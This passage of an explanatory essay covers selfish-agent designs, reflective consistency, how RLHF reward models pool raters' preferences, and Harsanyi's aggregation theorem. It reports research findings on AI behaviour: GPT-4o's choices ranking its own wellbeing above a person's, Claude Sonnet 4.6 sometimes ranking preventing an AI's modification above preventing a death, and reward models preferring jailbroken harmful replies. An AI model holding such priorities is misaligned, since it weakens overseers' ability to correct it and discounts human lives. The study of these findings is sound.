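Sen won that prize, so all three outcomes put the same man in the chair. Ferrante expects Sen to be clearly happier with the first than with the last, and is less certain how the middle one compares with either. On Lewis's account the difference makes sense, because the first outcome is a set of worlds in which the prize-winner has the chair, whoever he is, and the last is a property that Sen himself would have. Ferrante calls Sen impartial towards an outcome if Sen's attitude to it doesn't depend on which position in it is his own.

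Ferrante's only evidence is his sense of how a tactful guest would feel. A simpler explanation is that "The winner of the Nobel prize takes the chair" suggests that the chair is an honour, and Sen could approve of honouring prize-winners without any special attitude to "I". Ferrante himself suspects that the comparisons with the middle outcome are unclear because "Amartya Sen" may or may not bring the prize to mind.

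A value learner could still misinterpret Sen's choice of chair at the party. If its features record only who sits where, it will infer from his choice of a hard chair that he likes hard chairs, and seat him in one when it is the host. It needs a feature for whether the person sitting in the chair chose it, which a designer can add without using the word "I".

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

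The examples so far assume that people care specially about themselves. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how this is possible. If Ana's preference for her own welfare were about a named or described individual, her brain would need a description of that individual, and no one is born with one. Dai considers three ways a designer could make an agent selfish.

An agent needs no description of itself if its utility depends on the signals that reach it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. A commenter on Dai's post sees no mystery in human selfishness for much the same reason, because people are connected only to their own nervous systems and so feel only their own pains.

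Another approach is for the designer to create the agent with a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent. Dai's model for this is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might face and sticks to it after learning which situation it is in.

In the remaining design the utility function also ranges over worlds, but it narrows as the agent makes observations. The agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If Ana were such an agent, and woke in the hospital with no earlier observations, her care weights might develop like this:

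| What Ana has observed | Weight on Ana | Weight on Femi's mother | Weight on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The green ceiling of the ward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A nurse calling her "Cleo's mum" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every agent of this design follows the same rule, but each ends up caring about someone different. The rule would also exclude Cleo from the agent's concern, since she hasn't seen the ceiling, so it explains selfishness but would need an addition to explain why parents care about their children.

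Dai then asks which of the designs are reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent wouldn't want to replace its way of making decisions if it could. His test is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for, say, 1 unit. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10 units, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on tails has an expected gain of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 units.

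After the coin lands tails, the agent with perception-based utility expects only to lose a unit, so it refuses to pay. The narrowing agent also refuses, because it no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads. Both would therefore have wanted to change themselves before the toss. The agent with the built-in description pays and has no reason to change, because its utility function gives the heads case the same importance as before.

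Commenters on the post disputed whether AIXI has a definite answer here. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so it can't find itself in any world it considers. This may make AIXI a doubtful example, but a simpler case shows that the instability doesn't depend on AIXI.

Only one design is stable by this test, and Dai thinks no newborn could have it. He suggests that people either have one of the other two designs or once had one and have since changed themselves into agents with a fixed description. Another commenter proposed that evolution solves the puzzle, because agents that start with random preferences will mostly die out unless they favour themselves. Dai accepts that evolution made people selfish, if they are selfish, but he is asking how a brain implements selfishness and what this implies about what people's values are or should be.

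### One copy chooses

In the simpler case, suppose Ana is a complete egoist and a machine is about to copy her. One of the two resulting Anas will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other.

Before the copying, Ana regards both copies as her future self. If she gives them equal weight, keeping is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to her and giving is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so she wants the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy she is. Keeping is worth 1 to her and giving is worth nothing, so she keeps. The original Ana can foresee this, so she would want to turn herself into a different kind of agent before the machine starts.

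The earlier and later Anas can disagree without either being confused. Lewis's centred worlds describe both stages correctly, since the outcome in which the chooser gives has utility 2 when centred on the other copy and 0 when centred on the chooser. But the two Anas disagree because utility depends on which person is at the centre, the same feature that solved Lingens's problem.

If both copies have the choice, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 units each if both give and 1 each if both keep, but each copy gains a unit by keeping, whatever the other does. Exact copies who reason alike may each expect the other to choose as she does, in which case even an egoist may give, to get 2 units rather than 1. This reasoning doesn't apply to the original case, where only one copy chooses.

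Copying Ana causes much less trouble for her wish that Cleo thrive. There is still only one Cleo, so both Anas want the same child to thrive, and neither has a reason to change her preference. They would disagree about who gets to take her swimming, and they would also disagree if the machine had copied Cleo too. The argument against names is therefore strongest for self-regarding preferences and much weaker for a parent's concern about a particular child.

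### Pointing at oneself

Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai, argues that a person can point at herself without a built-in description. Nesov compares this to a file offset, a number stored in a computer that specifies how far into a file some data begins. The number contains no description of the data, and it would lead to different data on a computer with different files. But it still works if someone moves the whole computer. In the same way, Ana's brain can refer to Ana because it is in Ana.

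This comparison answers the question about newborns well. A baby doesn't need to know any facts about who it is to favour itself. It only needs a mechanism that acts on whichever body contains it. The comparison also explains that the robot wanted coffee for itself because its designer copied the offset to another machine without changing it.

Nesov also argues that someone can hand the preference to a different agent. That agent's fixed goal can be the welfare of a particular individual, in all the circumstances that individual might be in, and the agent would be reflectively consistent. The handover replaces the offset with what it points to, which doesn't require a full description written in advance. A commenter notes that a person's past brain state would work as a definition, and that others can learn about that state from her memories and from accounts of her behaviour.

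Copying is a harder test for this proposal. If someone copies the whole computer instead of moving it, there are two offsets, each pointing to its own data. If Ana hands her preference to an AI before the machine copies her, the AI's goal is Ana's welfare. Both copies are continuations of Ana, so if the AI counts them equally, it gives 2 units to the other copy. If the chooser hands over her preference after the copying, the AI's goal is the chooser's welfare, and it keeps 1 unit for her. Both AIs are stable and serve a particular individual, but they act differently, and the idea of pointing does not determine when the handover should happen.

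In the comments, Dai says that by selfishness he means caring about a particular individual who happens to be oneself, not just caring about a particular individual. The AI that received Ana's preference cares about someone other than itself, which is why it can be stable when she isn't. This may be all that matters to a designer, since an assistant can serve a selfish person without being selfish. Dai's question about what Ana herself should value remains open.

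Another commenter suggested treating selfishness as something the agent is still learning about. Such an agent wouldn't freeze its current values, because they are only its best estimate of whom the goal is about, and it would use further observations to improve that estimate. The commenter concludes that this more or less turns the narrowing design into the stable one with a built-in description. The suggestion works as long as there is a single right answer to learn. After the copying, however, each Ana could read all the evidence correctly and conclude that the goal is about her alone. Both live in the same world, so no fact about that world could make both conclusions right.

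### Freezing or rewinding

According to Dai, an AI of the narrowing design that could revise itself would freeze its values. It judges every change by its present values, and it satisfies those best if later observations can't alter them. If Ana were such an AI and froze her values after hearing the nurse, she would keep the weights in the last row of the table, 1 on herself and 0 on the others.

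Dai thinks people judge themselves differently, by something they call "normativity" or "philosophy" but don't understand well. Ana might decide she was wrong to let observations change her values at all. Seeing a green ceiling tells her where she is, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to stop caring about Ben. If she rewinds her values to correct this, undoing the nurse's remark restores her concern for Femi's mother, and undoing the ceiling restores her concern for Ben. With no observations left, every weight is 1 and she is no longer selfish. Anyone else who rewound that far would arrive at the same weights.

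Dai doesn't choose between freezing and rewinding. He also mentions a third possibility, that people might keep their unstable way of deciding because they value having one that isn't too alien to them. The argument for rewinding depends heavily on what the agent valued at the start. For concreteness, Dai supposed that the narrowing agent starts by caring about everyone. If it had started by caring only about people in Ana's village, rewinding would return it to caring only about them. And if people are selfish because their utility depends on their own perceptions, they have no earlier impartial values to recover.

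## What reward models learn from many people's judgements

Chatbot developers learn what people want mostly from people's judgements, not from watching them act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on raters' comparisons of replies to a prompt, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A preference about "my child" can come from the user who wrote the prompt or from the rater who judges the replies, and the reward model handles the two cases very differently.

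The standard reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It assumes that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores, and the noisy-rationality formula from IRL reduces to it when there are only two options. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The formula includes the prompt and the two replies but not the rater, so it makes the same prediction for Ana, for Ben and for someone with no children.

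This does no harm when raters judge on the user's behalf. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot how to help his son Dan with fractions. The raters have never met Dan, but they pick the reply that would help him because their instructions tell them to choose what serves the user best. When Ana asks about Cleo, they pick the reply that would help Cleo. One scoring function can fit both sets of judgements because each prompt shows whose child is involved. The reward model learns the self-referring form "help this user's child", with the user as the holder. If no reply ever helps the user's child at another child's expense, the comparisons fit "every parent's child thrives" just as well, as Ana's packed lunches did. To distinguish the two, raters would have to judge requests where children's interests conflict, such as one for a letter that gets Cleo moved up a waiting list.

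### Sixty parents against forty

Raters who have a stake of their own cause a different problem. Suppose the prompt asks which of two schools a district should fund, and the raters are parents who live there. Sixty per cent have children at school A and 40 per cent have children at school B. Each parent picks the reply that favours his or her own child's school. They all have the same self-referring preference, but the training data show only that A won 60 per cent of the comparisons. The best-fitting scores differ by

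r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A single parent who slightly preferred A and often answered carelessly would produce the same data. The model therefore treats the answers from B's families as random errors in reporting a shared preference for A.

A policy is the trained chatbot considered as a rule for choosing replies, and the policy that maximises this score always recommends A. If each family at A gains 1 unit of welfare when A gets the money, and each family at B loses 10, then funding A brings gains of 60 and losses of 400 for every 100 families. The comparisons don't record this difference in stakes, because each parent gives one answer whether they have 1 unit at stake or 10. This kind of pooling therefore follows the majority and does not maximise total welfare.

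In practice, developers also penalise the policy for moving far from the model they started with. If the starting model recommends each school half the time, the best policy under a penalty of strength λ recommends A with odds of exp(0.41/λ) to 1. It recommends A 60 per cent of the time when λ = 1, matching the split among parents, and 98 per cent of the time when λ = 0.1.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

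*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Raters' identities and their beliefs about the system they are judging are both examples. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred.

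Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model combines hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins when raters compare it with the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. The Borda count picks the option the majority prefers when there are two options, but may not when there are three.

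Suppose the district could also spend the money on a car park. A's families rank A first, then B, then the car park. B's families rank B first but prefer the car park to A, because they expect a richer A to hire away their teachers.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against the car park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fund B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
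| Build the car park | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores B highest, even though 60 per cent of parents prefer A to either alternative. B is also better for summed welfare, but the result changed because someone added a car park that nobody ranks first, not because of how much anyone would lose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also reward lying. If A's families claimed to prefer the car park to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win with 60 per cent.

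The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. Raters' passing moods might work like this, but having a child at one of the schools doesn't, because it raises the utility of one option for the parent and lowers that of the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility in every case from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

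Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it. They also note, however, that underweighting extreme utilities may sometimes be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

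Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single one. A wide distribution is a sign to developers that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. The test used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model's input did not include which criterion they had used. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness data, 77 per cent with the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent with both.

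The method also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers scored each reply by the first percentile of its distribution, the best version of their method preferred the harmful reply for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

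The method would help less with the two schools. A 60:40 split is equally consistent with a small average difference and little disagreement, or a large average difference and a lot of disagreement. Comparisons with further options could reveal the disagreement, and cautious scoring would then favour plans that neither group strongly dislikes. The district would still not learn which families stood to lose, or that they would lose ten times as much.

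### How much welfare pooling can lose

The school example assumed that parents always pick their own school. If they sometimes pick the other one, the comparisons carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each parent follows the logistic formula, with their own utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by β, the measure of reliability from IRL. Suppose also that B's families lose 1 if A gets the money, A's families gain 0.1, and β is 5. B's families then pick B more than 99 per cent of the time, but A's families pick A only 62 per cent of the time because they care so little. A wins about 38 per cent of all comparisons, so the reward model favours B.

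With these stakes, the majority prevails only if its members pick A more than five times out of six, which requires β above about 16. Parents may well be this consistent about their own child's school, even when they have little to gain, but raters comparing two summaries of a news story probably aren't. The noise that conveys information is therefore likely to be weakest where people know exactly what they want for themselves.

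*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model of noisy raters to study how badly preference training can serve people on average. It describes a standard reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's comparisons. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility is half of what it could have been.

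They prove that if each user supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. The proof uses a case in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one option and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from that option and a tiny amount from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every option wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. No method can then identify the minority's favourite from the comparisons, even though it has the highest average utility.

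This happens because the logistic curve flattens. At β = 5, a utility difference of 1 has only about 39 per cent as much effect on a rater's choices, per unit of utility, as a very small difference. A parent with a lot at stake therefore has less influence per unit of welfare than one who hardly cares.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. If the policy is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at β = 5. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, imagine three replies:

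- **A popular reply**, worth 1 to nearly everyone, which the starting model almost never writes.
- **A dull reply**, worth 0.1 to nearly everyone.
- **A niche reply**, worth 1 to one user in 5,000 and nothing to the rest.

Pooling can also favour a very small minority over everyone else. The few users who like the niche reply get nothing from the other two. Because of these users, with β = 10, raters choose the niche reply over the popular one slightly more often than they choose the dull reply over the popular one. If raters very rarely compare the dull and niche replies directly, the reward model scores the niche reply higher. Training can't change the language model enough to produce the popular reply, so the model ends up producing the niche one, although the dull reply's average utility is about 500 times as high.

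Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't give each reply a score. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over users. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, whatever the starting model and however far the policy moves. But the limit rises with β, so it guarantees nothing for parents who never waver. In the three-way choice with the car park, A beats both alternatives, so Nash learning funds A, while the Borda count funds B.

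Other researchers have tried to build different voting rules into training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a collective decision rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) makes the choice of rule explicit through the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. One of its loss functions corresponds to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats by a majority, and another to the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

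Changing the rule can fix faults in standard training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that, when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of a reply's features, standard training can rank a reply above one that every rater prefers. In the proof, the two replies have almost identical features, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data put them in the wrong order.

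None of these rules would help B's families in the original two-way choice. If 60 per cent of comparisons favour A, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all choose A, and so does Nash learning. The rules differ in how they combine rankings, but a ranking of two schools does not show how much a family would lose.

### Giving the reward model the user

The standard formula leaves out the person, but developers can include them with a user-conditioned reward model, r(x, y, u), where u identifies or describes the user. Such a model can learn that A's families prefer A and B's families prefer B, without treating either group's answers as noise.

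Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much matching replies to users can raise utility. In their example, half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two replies and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that chooses replies by user type gives everyone 1.

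Their algorithm conditions the policy itself on the groups a user belongs to. Groups can overlap, so a user might be both a parent and someone who works from home. The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the policies for their groups. After each comparison, it adjusts both the policies and their weights. In theory, it gives every group the same guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

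To test the new algorithm, they used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person for training, and measured welfare using the ratings of people held out of training. The six groups included everyone together and people with children. The largest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Training a single policy for everyone raised average welfare but made several groups worse off than random service would have.

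In a second study, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the new algorithm and 1.36 for Nash learning. Both studies used simulated comparisons. In the first, the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of the data.

Other work fits reward models to individuals. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests how well a reward model adapts to new people. In its experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the model trains on 100 or 150 comparisons from each known user and gets 50 from each new one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of replies of equal general quality, where only one reply meets a particular user's needs. Leading reward models did poorly on these pairs, so a model that can judge general quality may still fail to identify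 the reply a particular user needs. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that developers who have a reward model for a user don't have to train a separate chatbot for that person, because a shared chatbot can write several replies and the user's reward model can pick one.

The form of a preference that the model learns depends on how developers represent the user. If u is an account number with its own learned weights, the model learns the named form, such as "Ana favours Cleo's school". If u is a description such as "has a child at school B", the model can learn the rule that parents favour their own child's school. As in IRL, this rule also covers parents who have just signed up. The model can learn the rule only from users who differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) makes the similar point that learning individual recommendations requires a population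 whose differences reveal the features that matter.

Personalisation works well for coffee because each person can drink a different kind, but the district has only one budget. A chatbot conditioned on the user would tell A's families that A should get the money and B's families that B should, which doesn't help the school board decide.

The board can't simply add up the two groups' scores either. If parents always pick their own school, the best-fitting difference in scores grows without limit for both groups. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty on large scores, but the penalty would limit both differences to about the same size. The model would then represent B's families as caring about as much as A's, although B's families have ten times as much to lose.

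### Whether trained models treat people equally

It is hard to predict from the formula how a trained chatbot will weigh the interests of people other than its user. Raters who judge on behalf of users have no obvious reason to favour one stranger over another, but raters with a stake in the answer could teach the model to favour whomever most of them favour. Developers also start from a model trained on a huge amount of text, and that model may already be biased. Researchers have therefore tried to measure directly how trained chatbots weigh these interests.

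Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models many forced choices between two outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or some number in another. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that higher utilities predicted more frequent choices. For each group X, they then fitted a curve to the utility of N lives:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same fitted utility as a given number in the other. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were equivalent to one in Japan. Its choices also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. When asked directly, it may answer that it has no such preference. In a separate comparison of individuals' wellbeing, GPT-4o's choices ranked its own wellbeing above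 that of a middle-class American.

If these results reflect stable values, they show more than one kind of partiality. Favouring Japan over the United States is agent-neutral, like the named form, because any system that adopted the preference would favour the same country. GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing could be about GPT-4o by name or about whichever system is answering. GPT-4o's choices alone can't show which it is, but another model's choices about GPT-4o's wellbeing could.

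The curves would also differ from an impartial welfare goal even if every exchange rate between countries were one. A goal that sums welfare values the hundredth life as much as the first, whereas a logarithmic curve values it far less. However, the logarithmic shape may result from how the researchers inferred utilities from choice frequencies, since a model might distinguish 99 lives from 100 less reliably than one life from two.

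*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that forced choice itself produced the ranking of countries. It tested GPT-4o on every pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair, which shows that it can answer impartially when the format allows. This result does not fully explain the ten-to-one exchange rate, because the test averaged ratings for each country and did not estimate how many lives in one were worth a life in another. A model that used nationality only to break ties would still save ten Americans over one Japanese person, so tie-breaking alone would not produce that rate.

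The setting in which a question is asked also affects a model's choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In one experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes involving lives, money, animals and AI systems. The overall order was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video blog script, and in none in the other settings.

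Rankings of human lives were unstable in some models and steady in others. Between the two settings that differed most, the rank correlation was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About a quarter of the changes in rank for human lives were too large for chance to explain. Chance could explain the rest, since even a model that valued people in every region equally would give unstable rankings. These results don't show how much GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would vary, because Trhlik and colleagues did not test that model and their ratios compare utilities instead of numbers of lives.

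Even stable answers might not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A model that ranks countries consistently in a questionnaire might not apply the same ranking when dividing ten tutoring hours between Cleo and Femi.

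## The case that pooling produces impartial welfare

When parents compare two schools, their answers show which school they prefer but not how much each family stands to lose. If a designer also knew how strong everyone's preferences were, the pooled objective would have to be a weighted sum of people's utilities, according to an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. Ana's partiality to her child Cleo and Ben's partiality to his child Dan both enter this sum, and in simple cases the result counts the two children equally, even though each parent favors their own.

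### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument rests on a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved about lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities, such as tossing a coin for the last place at a school. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
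- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

By society's ranking Harsanyi meant one person's judgements about what is best for everyone. A designer can read it as the ranking that an AI system uses. It follows that society's utility for any state of the world s is

U(s) = a_1 u_1(s) + … + a_n u_n(s)

plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. The number a_i is the weight on person i's utility.

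The third assumption allows negative weights, so a system could satisfy it while counting Ben's preference for an outcome against that outcome. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives conditions that prevent this. If society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, which economists call strong Pareto, every weight is positive.

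All the utility functions in the sum take the same states as input, so a wish containing a word like "my" must first be restated with names. Ana and Ben would both endorse the sentence "my child should get the place", but Ana means Cleo and Ben means Dan. A designer who mistook this for unanimity would need a state in which both children get the single place, which is impossible. In the named form, u_Ana scores a state by how Cleo does in it, and u_Ben by how Dan does. The self-referring rule can supply the names, but the theorem applies only to the resulting functions.

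### Why the utilities add up

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof with an example of two people sharing out fruit. The same steps work for schools. Suppose one parent, Ana, cares only about Cleo's school and another, Ben, only about Dan's. Each school may be poor, decent or excellent, and each parent's scale runs from 0 for a poor school to 1 for an excellent one. Ana is indifferent between a decent school for Cleo and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of an excellent one and a 40 per cent chance of a poor one, so a decent school is worth 0.6 to her. By the same test, a decent school for Dan is worth 0.8 to Ben. On society's scale, two poor schools are worth 0 and two excellent ones are worth 1. The question is what two decent schools are worth on that scale.

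Consider two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both children decent schools and tails gives both poor ones. In the other, the coin decides which child gets a decent school, and the other child gets a poor one. Either way, each parent sees a 50 per cent chance of a decent school for his or her own child. Both are indifferent, so society must be too. Because society ranks lotteries by expected utility, this means that

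U(both decent) = U(only Cleo's decent) + U(only Dan's decent)

When Cleo's school is decent and Dan's is poor, Ana would be equally happy with a 60 per cent chance that Cleo's school is excellent, and Ben is indifferent. So society values that state at 0.6 a_Ana, where a_Ana is society's utility for an excellent school for Cleo and a poor one for Dan. By the same reasoning, the state where only Dan's school is decent is worth 0.8 a_Ben. Two decent schools are therefore worth 0.6 a_Ana + 0.8 a_Ben.

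As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this version of the proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. That assumption fails in families, because Ana also values whatever is good for Cleo. The theorem still holds, since Selinger's *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves it without assuming that people are selfish.

A short argument shows why selfishness isn't needed. Each lottery gives a list of everyone's expected utilities. Society is indifferent between lotteries with the same list, so its utility depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the new list is the average of the two old lists, and society's utility is the average of its two old utilities. A function that always preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The argument holds whether Ana's utility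 is high for selfish reasons or for other reasons.

However, unselfish preferences can make the weights ambiguous. If Cleo's grandfather wants exactly what Cleo wants, a total that counts her utility twice could come from a weight of 1 on each of them or a weight of 2 on Cleo alone. According to Pivato, the weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each person prefers one lottery to another in at least one case where everyone else is indifferent between the two.

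### A theorem for an AI's goal

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen applies the theorem to an AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes. He assumes that the AI and every person maximise expected utility, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that everyone agrees on how to rank at least one pair of options. These assumptions imply Harsanyi's, and Mennen concludes that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may choose an option that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative.

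For example, suppose a designer tries to make an AI value equality by having it maximise total utility minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. The AI can toss a coin for the good school place, which gives the winner's parent a utility of 1 and the loser's parent 0, or it can put both children in a mediocre class, which gives each parent 0.45. Ana and Ben both prefer the coin toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The AI scores the coin toss at 1 − 1 = 0, since the total and the gap will both be 1 whoever wins. It scores the mediocre class at 0.9, so it chooses the class. Mennen regards this as a reason to leave out the equality term. People who value equality for its own sake can instead conclude that unanimity about lotteries is not always decisive.

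Another objection in the comments on Mennen's post was that people don't maximise expected utility. One commenter replied that an extrapolation step would presumably produce rational preferences before the pooling began. A further objection was that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Mennen added this assumption explicitly and noted that without it people would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify other people to shift the total in their favour.

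The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Suppose the school proposes a contest for the place, and Ana is 90 per cent sure that Cleo would win while Ben is 90 per cent sure that Dan would. Both would rather have the contest than share the place, even if sharing were worth 0.6 to each. But only one of the two can win, so the contest's total value is 1, compared with 1.2 for sharing. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, shows that for a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, consistent pooling is impossible unless everyone, including the decision-maker, maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs. A reply in the comments on Mennen's post suggests using the preferences people would have if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. This would solve the problem with the contest, because Ana and Ben can't both be right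 about who is likely to win.

A harder objection concerns fairness. If Cleo and Dan would gain equally from the place, a sum with equal weights scores tossing a coin the same as giving the place to Cleo. Many people would prefer the coin, but no expected-utility maximiser can rank a lottery above both of its outcomes. A commenter describes two agents who expect to fight over the universe, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning everything. An AI that left neither worse off than the fight would have to prefer a coin toss between them to a certain victory for either. One proposed solution is to toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. The commenter objects that this AI would not reflect what the two wanted jointly.

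### Care received

Harsanyi's theorem describes the pooled goal in terms of people's utilities. To see whose welfare it promotes, substitute the care-weight formula, u_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j, into the sum. With a weight of 1 on everyone's utility, this gives

U = Σ_i u_i = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j = Σ_j (Σ_i w_ij) x_j

The last step only changes the order of addition. It collects everything that multiplies x_j, the welfare of person j, and finds that x_j counts in proportion to

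c_j = Σ_i w_ij

The sum c_j is the total care that j receives from everyone, including j. In the grid of care weights, each person's row shows how she divides her concern, and column j adds up to c_j. The pooled goal gives equal weight to everyone's welfare only if all the columns have the same total, which is possible even when every row is highly partial.

Suppose there are three one-parent families: Ana and Cleo, Ben and Dan, and Femi and his mother. Each parent gives a weight of 1 to themselves and 1 to their child. Each child cares only about themselves.

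| Who cares | Ana | Cleo | Ben | Dan | Femi's mother | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Femi's mother | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Femi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Care received** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Nobody in this grid gives any weight to another family's child, yet the pooled goal weights Cleo, Dan and Femi equally. If an AI system with this goal has ten hours of tutoring to give, and each hour does one unit of good for Cleo or three for Femi, it scores ten hours with Cleo at 20 and ten hours with Femi at 60, so it tutors Femi. A system with the generalised form of Ana's wish would do the same. The named forms of the parents' wishes add up to "every parent's child thrives", even though no parent has to accept that goal.

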